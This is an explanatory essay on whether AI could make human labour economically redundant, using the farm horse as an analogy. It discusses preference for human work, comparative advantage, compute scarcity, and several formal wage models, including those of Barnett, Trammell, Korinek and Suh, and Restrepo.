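Brynjolfsson and McAfee see the wish for human contact as the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy. People go to plays and matches to watch other people, and regulars return to a bar partly for the welcome. In such cases a machine that performs just as well, even an AGI, is not a substitute, because the customer is paying for the person. How much work this would leave for people depends on how much customers spend on human contact.

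According to Albrecht, demand for human labour would collapse completely only if no money spent anywhere paid for human work at any stage of production. Any purchase can be traced back through its suppliers to find all the human work it contains, using the method that made Leontief famous. A cup of coffee, for example, contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver and the farmer. The demand for labour therefore depends on how much people spend in total, which products they spend it on and how much human work goes into each product.

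Albrecht then supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy completely. The other 15% of spending goes to things such as elder care, surgery, live performance and skilled trades, and at least 30% of that money pays for human labour. Labour's share of all spending, *S*, is then

*S* ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045,

or at least 4.5%, since the automated part of the economy can't contribute less than nothing.

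Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but both numbers are assumptions and could be lower. If only 2% of spending went to such things, and human labour made up 10% of their cost, the same calculation would give 0.2%. Defining collapse as a fall to zero is also very strict. A few ranches, police forces and Amish farms still use working horses, so by this definition the demand for horses' work has not collapsed either.

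A 4.5% share would be a drastic fall from the 55% to 67% of value added (roughly, what a firm earns from sales minus what it pays its suppliers) that workers receive in the industries Albrecht compares. If we take 60% as typical, total income would have to grow about thirteenfold before a 4.5% share paid workers as much in total as they receive now. Albrecht points out that the total paid to workers can rise while labour's share of income shrinks, and expects AI to make the economy grow.

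Two economists, Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, disagree about how long the preference for human work will hold up. Trammell's essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), begins with a case where it wins completely. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and *L* the amount of human work, and let the person's satisfaction be

*u* = 10(1 − exp(−*K*)) + (1 − exp(−*L*)).

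Here exp(−*K*) is 1 when *K* is zero and shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, so machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only up to 1, which makes the preference for human work mild. But prices depend on the satisfaction that one more unit brings, and for machine-made goods this eventually falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles. If *L* stays at 1, human work receives 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and almost 99% when *K* is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their money on human work such as concerts.

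Trammell thinks standard economic models overlook this possibility, but still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run. One reason is that human work would not be the only scarce thing, since natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented inventions are scarce too. Lawyers, armies and advertisers compete with one another, so each side may keep buying more of whatever helps it win, however much it already has. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2% of GDP, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation for less than 0.6%.

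A more surprising reason is time. Watching a play takes an evening that could have gone to something else, and the better the alternatives become, the more that evening costs. Trammell writes this as

*u* = (1 − *L*) × *N*(1 − exp(−*K*)) + *L*,

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time spent on something human-made, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. Moving a little more time to the human-made good gains 1 unit of satisfaction for each unit of time, and loses *N*(1 − exp(−*K*)). Once that loss exceeds 1, the best choice of *L* is zero, even if the human work is free. Trammell compares it with offering people free rides on slow, bumpy horses. The same goes for other things that people have in limited amounts, such as appetite, stamina and space at home.

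Human work can in this way have negative value to the customer even when no worker makes a mistake. But the customer can stay away, just as an employer can decline to hire, so the price is zero. Only someone who had to attend the play would suffer the loss.

Trammell's last main reason is that companies keep inventing new things to buy. Original Coca-Cola made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and now makes up less than 20%, even though the company controls the supply and many people are attached to the brand. Rival firms invented hundreds of new drinks instead of selling more and more of a single alternative. Similarly, economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Singers still receive almost none of the world's income, because people can now buy new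 products such as cars and smartphones.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as AI makes standard goods cheap, people will have more money left and will shift their spending towards what Imas calls the relational sector. This covers work where the person providing a service is part of its value, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. Imas relies on research into earlier shifts from farms to factories and then to services, which attributes over 75% of the change to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Starbucks spent years automating its coffee shops, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

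Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people will pay more for a product when the experimenters bar others from buying it. According to Imas, people would pay roughly twice as much, although the product was identical, the exclusion was random and the buyers were anonymous. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints described as involving AI to different degrees. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-generated prints by 21%. Imas concludes that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however many copies exist.

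That is good evidence that buyers treat the two kinds of print differently, but it only partly supports Imas's conclusion. AI-generated prints also gained value from being exclusive. The experiment measured how much exclusivity adds to the price of a picture, and a patient's reasons for wanting a human nurse are presumably different. A preference for human work also doesn't always make people willing to pay more for it. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. People rated the story lower when it was labelled as an AI's work, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it.

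On the history, the two economists are partly answering different questions. Imas accepts that labour's overall share of income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies. Imas cites what billionaires buy today and the nearly 50 million Americans who already work in the more relational parts of the economy. A commenter under the essay, evidently Trammell, objects that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet societies that have since become hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on them, presumably because there are so many new things to buy. Billionaires today can choose only among the goods of 2026, so their purchases can't show how people will choose among goods that nobody has invented yet.

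Counting only performers leaves out waiters, coaches and therapists, whom some customers would choose over any machine. Imas's count of 50 million is too broad, because schools and hospitals employ many of those people for work that no machine can yet do, and the count would shrink if machines learned to do it. Demand for human work purely because it is human lies somewhere between the two counts, and nobody has measured it. Such demand can last. Americans still keep millions of horses because they like them, long after the demand for their pulling power almost disappeared.

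Trammell has the stronger argument about the long run, since Imas's only answer to the steady arrival of new goods is that its effect has not dominated so far. But a labour share close to zero would not by itself mean that people had become as economically redundant as horses. Trammell notes that wages could still keep rising, just as Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, although their share of world income is small.

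### How general the machines are in late 2026

One way to measure how far machines can replace people is to give them whole jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with freelance projects that clients had paid for. The index is the share of projects in which an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Later results are in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

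| Best result | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.17% |
| July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | 15.8% |
| November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41.3% |

Because the index scores finished projects, an agent gets no credit for doing only most of the tasks in a bundle. That makes the rise more impressive than a similar rise on a test of separate tasks. But a freelancer can do these projects alone at a computer, with no physical work and little of the meeting and persuading that fills the senior jobs Furman describes.

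Other tests suggest that ordinary jobs are harder for AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Yet some human advantages that once looked safe have gone. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that people were still better at producing useful new ideas in most fields, but according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing before its release.

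Machines are not yet general substitutes for people, even in remote work, but the range of work they can do is growing very quickly. The tractor took from about 1920 to 1940 to become a general substitute for the farm horse.

### What employment figures can and cannot reveal

So far there is little sign of displacement in the American labour market as a whole. Smith reports that the employment rate among people of prime working age is near its record high. Even the number of translators has held steady. In a Census Bureau survey, most firms said AI had not changed their number of employees, and among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. Of the firms using AI, 44% said it helped with work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it did something nobody had been doing before.

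Smith also cites an estimate by *The Economist* that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers or analysts have attributed to it since mid-2023. Many of the new jobs are in building data centres, much as the railways once created extra work for horses.

Figures like these are decent evidence about the machines firms use now. They count against the more extreme short-term forecasts, and against the idea that mass layoffs follow as soon as AI reaches some level of ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that idea in an essay quoted by Willison (2026), pointing out that it has failed even in software engineering, where there are few regulatory barriers.

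The same figures are weak evidence about later machines, as the history of horses shows. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840, according to Albrecht, and more than 21 million horses and mules by 1900, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee. The number grew even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. Economists call the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour fallacy". Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s dismissing fears for the horse as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", citing decades of growth as proof. But most of the horses working off farms were gone by 1925.

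Demand for horses grew before 1910, but that growth depended on there being many jobs that railways and steam engines could not do. It was no evidence of what would happen once a machine could do those jobs too. Similarly, we should expect steady human employment in 2026 whether AI never becomes a general substitute for human labour or becomes one in ten years, so steady employment is little evidence of which will happen.

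Human industries have followed the same path. Albrecht describes research by the economist James Bessen on textiles, steel and cars. Power looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Employment in textiles rose for decades, and an observer during that time would have been right to think the power loom was good for jobs. Employment fell only once demand stopped growing fast enough to make up for the labour saved.

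Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technological revolutions appeared in economic data only years or decades after the technology arrived, once businesses had reorganised to use it.

Prices and breeding of farm horses fell sharply years before the number of animals did. The closest human equivalents are probably starting wages and the hiring of young people, because employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. Furman already sees difficult problems in certain parts of the labour market. But Smith cites a 2026 study by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens in which companies that adopted more AI tended to hire more people, including in entry-level jobs. Growing companies may simply be quicker to adopt AI, in which case their hiring is weak evidence of what happens to beginners elsewhere.

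## Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Even if machines became better than people at every job, many economists would still expect people to have work, because a firm with a limited number of machines gains by using them where their lead is greatest and leaving other work to people. David Ricardo published this principle, called comparative advantage, in 1817 to explain foreign trade. Optimists who rely on it are right that being worse at everything does not make a worker useless, but a comparative advantage does not guarantee that anyone will want the worker, since horses had one too and could keep it after farmers had stopped wanting them.

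### What the theorem proves

In Ricardo's example, part of which the Future of Freedom Foundation quotes, making a certain quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year in England and 90 in Portugal. Making a certain quantity of wine takes 120 men a year in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs fewer men for both goods. If each country makes both quantities for itself, the two need 390 men in total. They need only 360 to produce the same amounts if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, so the other 30 men can make something extra.

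The saving comes from a difference in opportunity cost. To make one lot of wine, England gives up 1.2 lots of cloth (120 ÷ 100) and Portugal only about 0.89 (80 ÷ 90), so Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine. England has it in cloth, because the country with the lower opportunity cost for one of two goods has the higher opportunity cost for the other.

The theorem of comparative advantage concerns two producers who can each make two goods at constant rates. Both already exist, each has a fixed amount of labour or machinery, and trading costs them nothing. If their opportunity costs differ and both are making some of each good, they can increase the total output of both goods by each shifting towards the good it can make at a lower opportunity cost than the other producer. This holds however much more productive one of them is. If their opportunity costs are equal, as they are for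 perfect substitutes, specialising brings no gain, but the less productive producer still adds to total output.

Comparative advantage does not determine how the two countries share the gain. England would accept as little as 0.83 lots of wine for one lot of cloth, because the men who make the cloth could make that much wine instead. Portugal would give up to about 1.13. Any price in between leaves both better off. For a worker who trades with the owners of machines, the lower end of the range is whatever the worker could produce alone, which may not be enough to live on.

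The theorem also takes both producers as given, so it can't show whether either is worth the cost of its upkeep. That hardly matters for England, whose existence was not in question, but a farmer has to decide whether a horse is worth keeping.

### A horse and a tractor

For example, a farmer might have one horse, one tractor and three acres to plough each day. In a day the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer sells any haulage they can do on top of the ploughing. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, although the tractor ploughs five times as fast.

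If the horse ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor ploughs the other two in two-fifths of the day and hauls 30 ton-miles in the remaining time. If the horse hauls instead, the tractor has to plough all three acres, and the farm sells only 25 ton-miles, 5 from the horse and 20 from the tractor. Without the horse, the farm sells 20. The horse's marginal product is therefore 10 ton-miles a day if the farmer uses it for ploughing.

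Whether to keep the horse depends on the price of those 10 ton-miles. Suppose its feed and care cost $3 a day.

| Price of a ton-mile | Horse adds per day | Feed and care | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5 | $3 | $2 |
| $0.30 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| $0.20 | $2 | $3 | −$1 |

The farmer should get rid of the horse once the price drops below 30 cents, or more generally below a tenth of the horse's daily upkeep. The horse's comparative advantage is the same in every row, because it still gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre while the tractor gives up 10. It also frees as much tractor time at 20 cents as at 50, but at 20 cents the farmer loses a dollar a day by keeping it.

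Cheaper feed, which American farmers did get, only delays the horse's replacement. If upkeep fell to $1.50, the threshold for replacing the horse would drop from 30 cents to 15.

How a better tractor affects the horse's value depends on which jobs it does faster. If it becomes twice as fast at both, the horse's acre still frees 10 ton-miles, because it saves the tractor half as much time but the tractor hauls twice as much per hour. If only the tractor's hauling speed doubles, the acre frees 20 ton-miles, and the horse becomes more valuable at any given price of haulage. If only its ploughing speed doubles, the acre frees 5 ton-miles, no more than the horse could haul itself, so the horse loses its comparative advantage in ploughing. A better tractor can therefore reduce the horse's value either by improving more at ploughing than at hauling, or by making haulage so plentiful that its price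 falls.

### Why optimists expect work to last

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) call it "nonsensical" to suggest that computers and robots will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in all activities. They are right by the definition of comparative advantage. They conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks even when robots can do considerably more than in 2015.

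They also suggest that if someone as brilliant as Ricardo could be badly wrong about how machinery would affect the demand for labour, modern economists should be wary of predicting the end of work, since nobody can list the products and occupations that do not exist yet. They do not see working less as a disaster either. In the rich western economies, annual hours per employee fell by about half between 1870 and 1998, from roughly 2,950 to 1,500.

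However, having a useful task is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Equitable Growth's reply replaces "workers" with "horses" in Mokyr and colleagues' sentence, and suggests that someone could just as easily have said it a century ago. The horse on the imaginary farm has a useful task in every row of the table. Mokyr and colleagues nearly concede the point, since they think the state may need to supplement the wages of some classes of workers.

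Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in March 2024, starts from a more demanding premise, that AI becomes better than people at every conceivable task. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because the capitalist's time is limited and better spent making deals. For AI, Smith argues, the equivalent limit is compute, the computing capacity it runs on. The world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it.

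In Smith's example, a unit of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the compute does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the compute sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. The doctor therefore keeps the job even though AI is five times as good at it. The doctor would lose the job if the best other use of the compute were worth less than about $800, the difference in value between the two appointments, assuming the doctor has no other work.

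Readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that abundant AI makes society richer, so people bid more for its most valuable uses, and diverting it to less valuable uses costs more. In a rich enough society, people might readily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, brings wages and prices into the argument. Let *w* be a day's wage and *c* the price of a unit of compute. In task *j*, a worker produces *L*(*j*) a day and a unit of compute produces *A*(*j*). The worker is the cheaper choice when

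*w*/*L*(*j*) < *c*/*A*(*j*).

If AI kept improving at everything while *w* and *c* stayed the same, this condition would eventually fail in every task. But Hendrickson points out that firms would then want more compute and less labour, so wages would fall relative to the price of compute until workers were cheaper for at least one task. Adding more AI agents does not avoid this, because each one needs compute and helps bid up its price. Hendrickson also expects a richer economy to split work into finer tasks and invent new ones, especially if labour is cheap.

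Firms already seem to choose roughly this way. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) built an index of comparative advantage from workers' productivity relative to their pay and from AI's productivity and cost. The index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for a measure based only on how exposed their tasks are to AI. The fit may be partly circular, because the researchers inferred AI's costs from observed adoption.

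Hendrickson's condition sets no lower limit on the wage. Suppose a worker writes 4 reports a day, and $1,000 of compute writes 40. A machine-written report costs $25, so the worker can earn up to $100 a day. If the same compute later writes 400 reports, that maximum falls to $10, unless the price of compute also rises tenfold. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 essay, warns that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Hendrickson accepts that comparative advantage offers little comfort if everyone is living at subsistence.

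### When firms can add more machines

The price of compute can rise tenfold and stay there only if suppliers cannot build much more at close to the old cost. The blogger Steve Newman raised this in emails with Smith, asking why someone who cared only about material wealth would feed and house workers with resources that could go into more chip factories (Newman 2024, *Conversation with Noah Smith*).

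In the farm example, a tractor earns $25 a day from haulage at 50 cents a ton-mile. If anyone can put another tractor to work for $10 a day, with all its costs included, people will keep adding tractors until the price falls to 20 cents and a day's haulage earns only $10. The horse's acre then saves a fifth of a tractor's day, worth $2, which is less than the horse's upkeep. Hendrickson's formula gives the same limit. The horse cannot be worth more than the tractor time it saves, and nobody will pay much more than $10 a day for that time, however much haulage people want.

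Smith is right that a low physical cost does not by itself make the opportunity cost low. If the number of tractors were fixed, growing demand could keep raising the value of their time, and the value of the horse's work would rise with it. But if suppliers can make more tractors, the opportunity cost of tractor time cannot stay far above the cost of adding capacity.

*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, a 2026 post that Seyed M. Hosseini co-wrote, distinguishes two reasons why people might still cook even if robots can cook better. A robot meal might cost $200 to produce, or it might cost $1 but require compute that could earn more in another industry. The second reason, which is Smith's, is the one that weakens as suppliers add compute.

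Ricardo recognised that the pattern of trade depends on capacity staying where it is. In a passage reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Articles of Interest*, he wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would gain if the capital and labour that made cloth in England moved to Portugal, which would then make both wine and cloth. England keeps its cloth industry because capital does not move easily between countries. A company that can build another data centre is more like a Portugal that can attract England's capital. Ricardo also did not think that comparative advantage made workers safe from machines. In a chapter added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* four years after the book first appeared, he admitted to "a considerable change" of opinion about machinery.

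Smith expects compute to remain scarce mainly because of Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answered that companies could still build new factories, or more factories of the previous generation, and Smith agreed. A more expensive factory does not necessarily make computing more expensive, because newer factories also make better chips.

A May 2026 article on Econlib bases its case on physical limits. The cost of running an AI system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but the article estimates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before their parts are as small as a single atom. This limits what fits on one chip, but companies can still make more chips. Chips also did not become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come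 from elsewhere, such as better software. Even another 140-fold fall in the cost of machine work would reduce the most the report writer could earn from $100 a day to about 70 cents.

Scarce compute is more likely to protect people in the short run, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Over decades, it protects them only if something keeps the cost of adding more AI high.

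### Energy and land that people also need

In 2026 Smith reposted the essay and clarified that it had argued only that people might keep well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. Smith argues that horses were replaced because they needed land for stables and people's time, both of which became more profitable in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. Food was less important because it was getting cheaper.

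For people, Smith worries about energy, which they need as much as AI does. If the owners of AI bid up the price of energy far enough, people could become unable to afford fuel or even food. The cost of upkeep would then rise while machines were reducing the value of human work, which is worse than what happened to the horses. Smith mentions a precedent from India, where growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in the late 1800s.

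In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the English economist Nassau Senior considered whether a machine could consume more of the goods labourers live on than it produced. He thought this could apply only to horses and working cattle, which he called "animated machines". Data centres do not eat, but they use land and electricity that people also want, so Senior's exception may no longer be confined to animals.

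By the end of their emails, Newman and Smith agreed on most of the argument. If there is a natural limit on the supply of AI, comparative advantage should leave people with plenty of work. If there is none, a government could create one, for example by limiting the electricity that data centres use, or it could share the income from natural resources. Without a limit or shared income, many people could become very poor, although Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced the full range of human skills. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit.

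Limiting AI would be like banning additional tractors on the farm. The ban keeps the price of haulage at 50 cents and the horse in work, but everyone gets less haulage. Sharing out the income instead lets output grow, but people then live on what they receive as citizens, whatever their work is worth.

A person with such an income is closer to the situation in Ricardo's theorem, because their upkeep is covered whether or not they work. But they may not want a job. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* notes that a generous basic income would make it easier to turn down low-paid work, while people without one might keep working for very low wages.

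### The cost of dealing with people

The theorem assumes that trade is costless, but an employer has to explain a job and check the result. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* gives the example of chimpanzees, which presumably have a comparative advantage in something. Nobody employs them for it because training them and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. People are much easier to work with because they can read instructions and ask questions, and AI could make it cheaper to brief them and check their work. But if the gain from employing someone becomes small enough, even a modest cost can exceed it.

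Suppose an archive that uses AI for most of its work could also employ a person to transcribe 20 old letters a day. Instructing this person and checking the work costs $50 a day, however much the letters are worth, and the person needs $30 a day to live on.

| Value of a transcribed letter | Worker adds per day | Instructing and checking | Left to pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
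| $3 | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| $2 | $40 | $50 | −$10 |

At $5 a letter, the archive can pay a living wage. At $3 it can pay only $10, so the job suits someone with another income. At $2 it loses money even if the person works for nothing and somebody else pays for their food. The cost of dealing with people is therefore a harder obstacle than upkeep, because neither lower pay nor public support removes it. Albrecht similarly argues that if a person working with an AI produces only slightly more than the AI would alone, the difference does not justify a human wage.

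Employers could reduce the cost by giving people longer assignments. If one briefing and one check, for $50 in all, were enough for a five-day week, the person would transcribe 100 letters. Even at $2 a letter, that work would be worth $200, leaving $150, or $30 a day, which is just enough to live on. So if machines do most of the work, people may do best in large, self-contained jobs. This gives some reason to doubt Hendrickson's expectation that work will split into finer tasks, since every extra handover has a cost.

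The marginal product is positive even in the last row of the table, where the net value is negative before the archive pays any wage. The archive ends the day with 20 more letters transcribed, worth $40, but spends $50 on instruction and checking to get them. If that cost fell to $35, the archive could pay the worker $5 and break even. But a worker who spoiled letters would leave the archive worse off even if instruction and checking were free.

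This assumes that the archive can buy the extra supervision. Suppose instead that its only supervisor works fixed hours and has to give up transcribing $50 worth of letters to supervise the newcomer. The archive gains $40 of work and loses $50, so its total output falls by $10. The newcomer's marginal product is now negative, even though every letter they transcribe is correct.

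## What sets wages if machines can do all work

Comparative advantage does not stop wages from falling below upkeep, so what people could earn after AGI depends on what else is scarce. Several economists have built formal models of this. In all of them employers compete, so the wage equals the worker's marginal product. The models differ in what limits production once machines can do everything, which might be land, tools, compute or the number of jobs worth doing. Depending on that limit, wages can rise forever, settle at a fraction of today's level or fall to zero.

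### Many more workers on the same land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*.

Here *Y* is output, *L* is the number of workers, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1 at most. The marginal product of a worker, and therefore the wage, is

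*w* = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*.

AGI can do whatever a worker can, so Barnett counts it as part of *L*. Because *a* − 1 is negative, the wage falls if *L* grows while everything else stays the same. If *a* is 0.6, ten times as many workers using the same capital would each earn 60% less.

Barnett thinks this could happen quickly, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. But AGI could also help to build railways and invent better technology. If *a* and *b* add to 1 and capital grows as fast as labour, the wage does not change.

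Barnett's long-run argument relies on resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land. Suppose land has its own exponent, *c*, and the three exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital then grow together, the wage still falls because each worker has less land. The world worked roughly this way before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept most people close to subsistence. Afterwards, technology improved faster than the population grew. Barnett thinks technology could stay ahead for many years after AGI arrives, but not indefinitely. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

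How fast limited land lowers wages depends on land's exponent. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital only halves the wage, and doubling the productivity of technology would cancel the loss. Wages would fall further if land were harder to replace than this formula assumes.

In an economy without machines that replace people, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the resulting scarcity of labour pushes wages back up. AGI removes this floor. It can keep working as long as its output covers the cost of its energy, and Barnett expects that it will eventually need less energy than a person to do the same work. Its owners could also outbid people for farmland, as Smith fears they might outbid them for energy.

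Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal estimates, since the model contains no dates. They cover only wages, and Barnett expects that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

### Whether more machines must lower pay

Trammell takes up the same question in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* and finds that machines able to replace people perfectly do not have to lower pay. In the simplest case, output is

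*Y* = *AK* + *BL*,

where *K* now includes robots and *B* is what one person produces. The wage is *B*, however many robots there are. People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell's answer is that the kilowatt-hour has become far more valuable, so the owner of the power station earns more, but nothing has made the person less productive.

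If people and machines still help each other slightly, additional machines raise wages. Trammell's example is

*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*))².

If *B* and *L* are both 1, raising *AK* from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 2 to 11 but lowers labour's share of income from 50% to 9%.

In Trammell's basic cases, wages reliably fall only if machines are very close substitutes for people and some other resource, such as land in Barnett's example, becomes scarce as the economy grows. Trammell thinks this scarcity matters little today, because owners of natural resources receive only a small share of income. Barnett commented that the two analyses agree on the conditions, and that these are plausible in the long run.

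However, the *B* in Trammell's formula does not show how a person's output depends on their equipment. Firms that can buy robots may provide less equipment, and Trammell models this choice. Suppose that a firm's equipment earns $1 for every $2 of wages, which is close to the usual split between capital and labour. A robot earns the same as a worker, so the equipment for each worker earns half as much as a robot. Firms invest until a dollar spent on equipment earns the same as a dollar spent on robots, so each worker ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot.

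If each worker has $100,000 of equipment today, the wage ends up as follows.

| Price of a robot | Equipment per worker | Wage compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $200,000 | 26% higher |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | Unchanged |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | 37% lower |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 63% lower |

These figures apply once the economy has enough capital for firms to want robots at that price, and they leave out other improvements in technology. They show that cheap robots can reduce pay even when land is plentiful. The effect depends on the price of robots relative to the tools they work with, so an advance that makes both cheaper in the same proportion does not reduce pay in this way.

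### A rise followed by a collapse

In the two previous models, AGI has already arrived. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines wages before it arrives. It divides work into tiny tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the others. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one kind limits how much the others can add to output.

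Automating another task has two opposite effects on wages. It puts plentiful machinery to work where labour was scarce, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds people into fewer tasks, so labour becomes less scarce. The first effect is stronger early on, so wages rise until the second overtakes it, and then they fall.

In one of their examples, the economy has equal amounts of labour and machinery, measured by how much of a task each can do. Their formula gives a wage of 1 before any automation. The wage peaks at about 1.46 when machines can do 29% of the tasks, and falls back to 1 when they can do half. By then there are more people than the human-only tasks require, so some have to do tasks that machines can also do, and competition for workers gives everyone the same pay as a machine.

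Wages can fall much more suddenly. A second example has ten times as much machinery as labour, and its tasks depend on one another more strongly. Wages keep growing until machines can do about 80% of the tasks. Once that share passes about 83%, wages fall by roughly 85%. By 91%, labour is no longer scarce, although the remaining 9% of tasks still need a person.

Rich countries seem to be on the rising part of this path. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of income in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. This is encouraging about the next step in automation, but wages in Korinek and Suh's model also rise shortly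 before a collapse.

The outcome depends on a race between automation and investment, because additional machinery makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions.

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise steadily, roughly in line with output |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
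| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, after which some tasks stay hard to automate | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If harder tasks never run out, wages collapse under the paper's chosen numbers only when machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Below that rate, investment can keep up with automation.

In these simulations the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 by their formula to 0.5 after full automation. Trammell argues that the final level is arbitrary because it depends on which features of the economy one holds constant while machines become better substitutes. Trammell also reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. The size of the fall is therefore much less certain than its cause, which is that people lose the extra pay they earned for being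 scarce.

Korinek and Suh also added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income. Even in the slowest version, wages then peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. This supports Barnett, but the calculation leaves out improvements in technology. When they let AI automate research as well, faster progress raised everyone's returns, including wages.

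### Pay for the compute a person saves

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines the long-run outcome for an economy in which AGI can do any work with enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Other work is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue even if the amount of it stays the same. This perhaps includes crafts, hospitality and the courts.

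Machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, since otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back the whole economy. People may still do some of it alongside them. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *P* × (*Q* + *S*),

where *Q* is the supply of compute, *S* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and *P* is what a unit of compute produces. People and computers now simply add to each other's output.

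In Restrepo's model, a worker earns what the compute needed to replace them would produce. If replacing an accountant would take 50 units of compute, and each unit produces $1,000 a year, the accountant earns $50,000 a year. The same limit applied to the horse, which could be worth no more than the tractor time it saved. Doubling the world's compute does not change this wage. Better software lowers it, as it did for the report writer in the previous section, but Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually reach a limit, so wages stay above zero.

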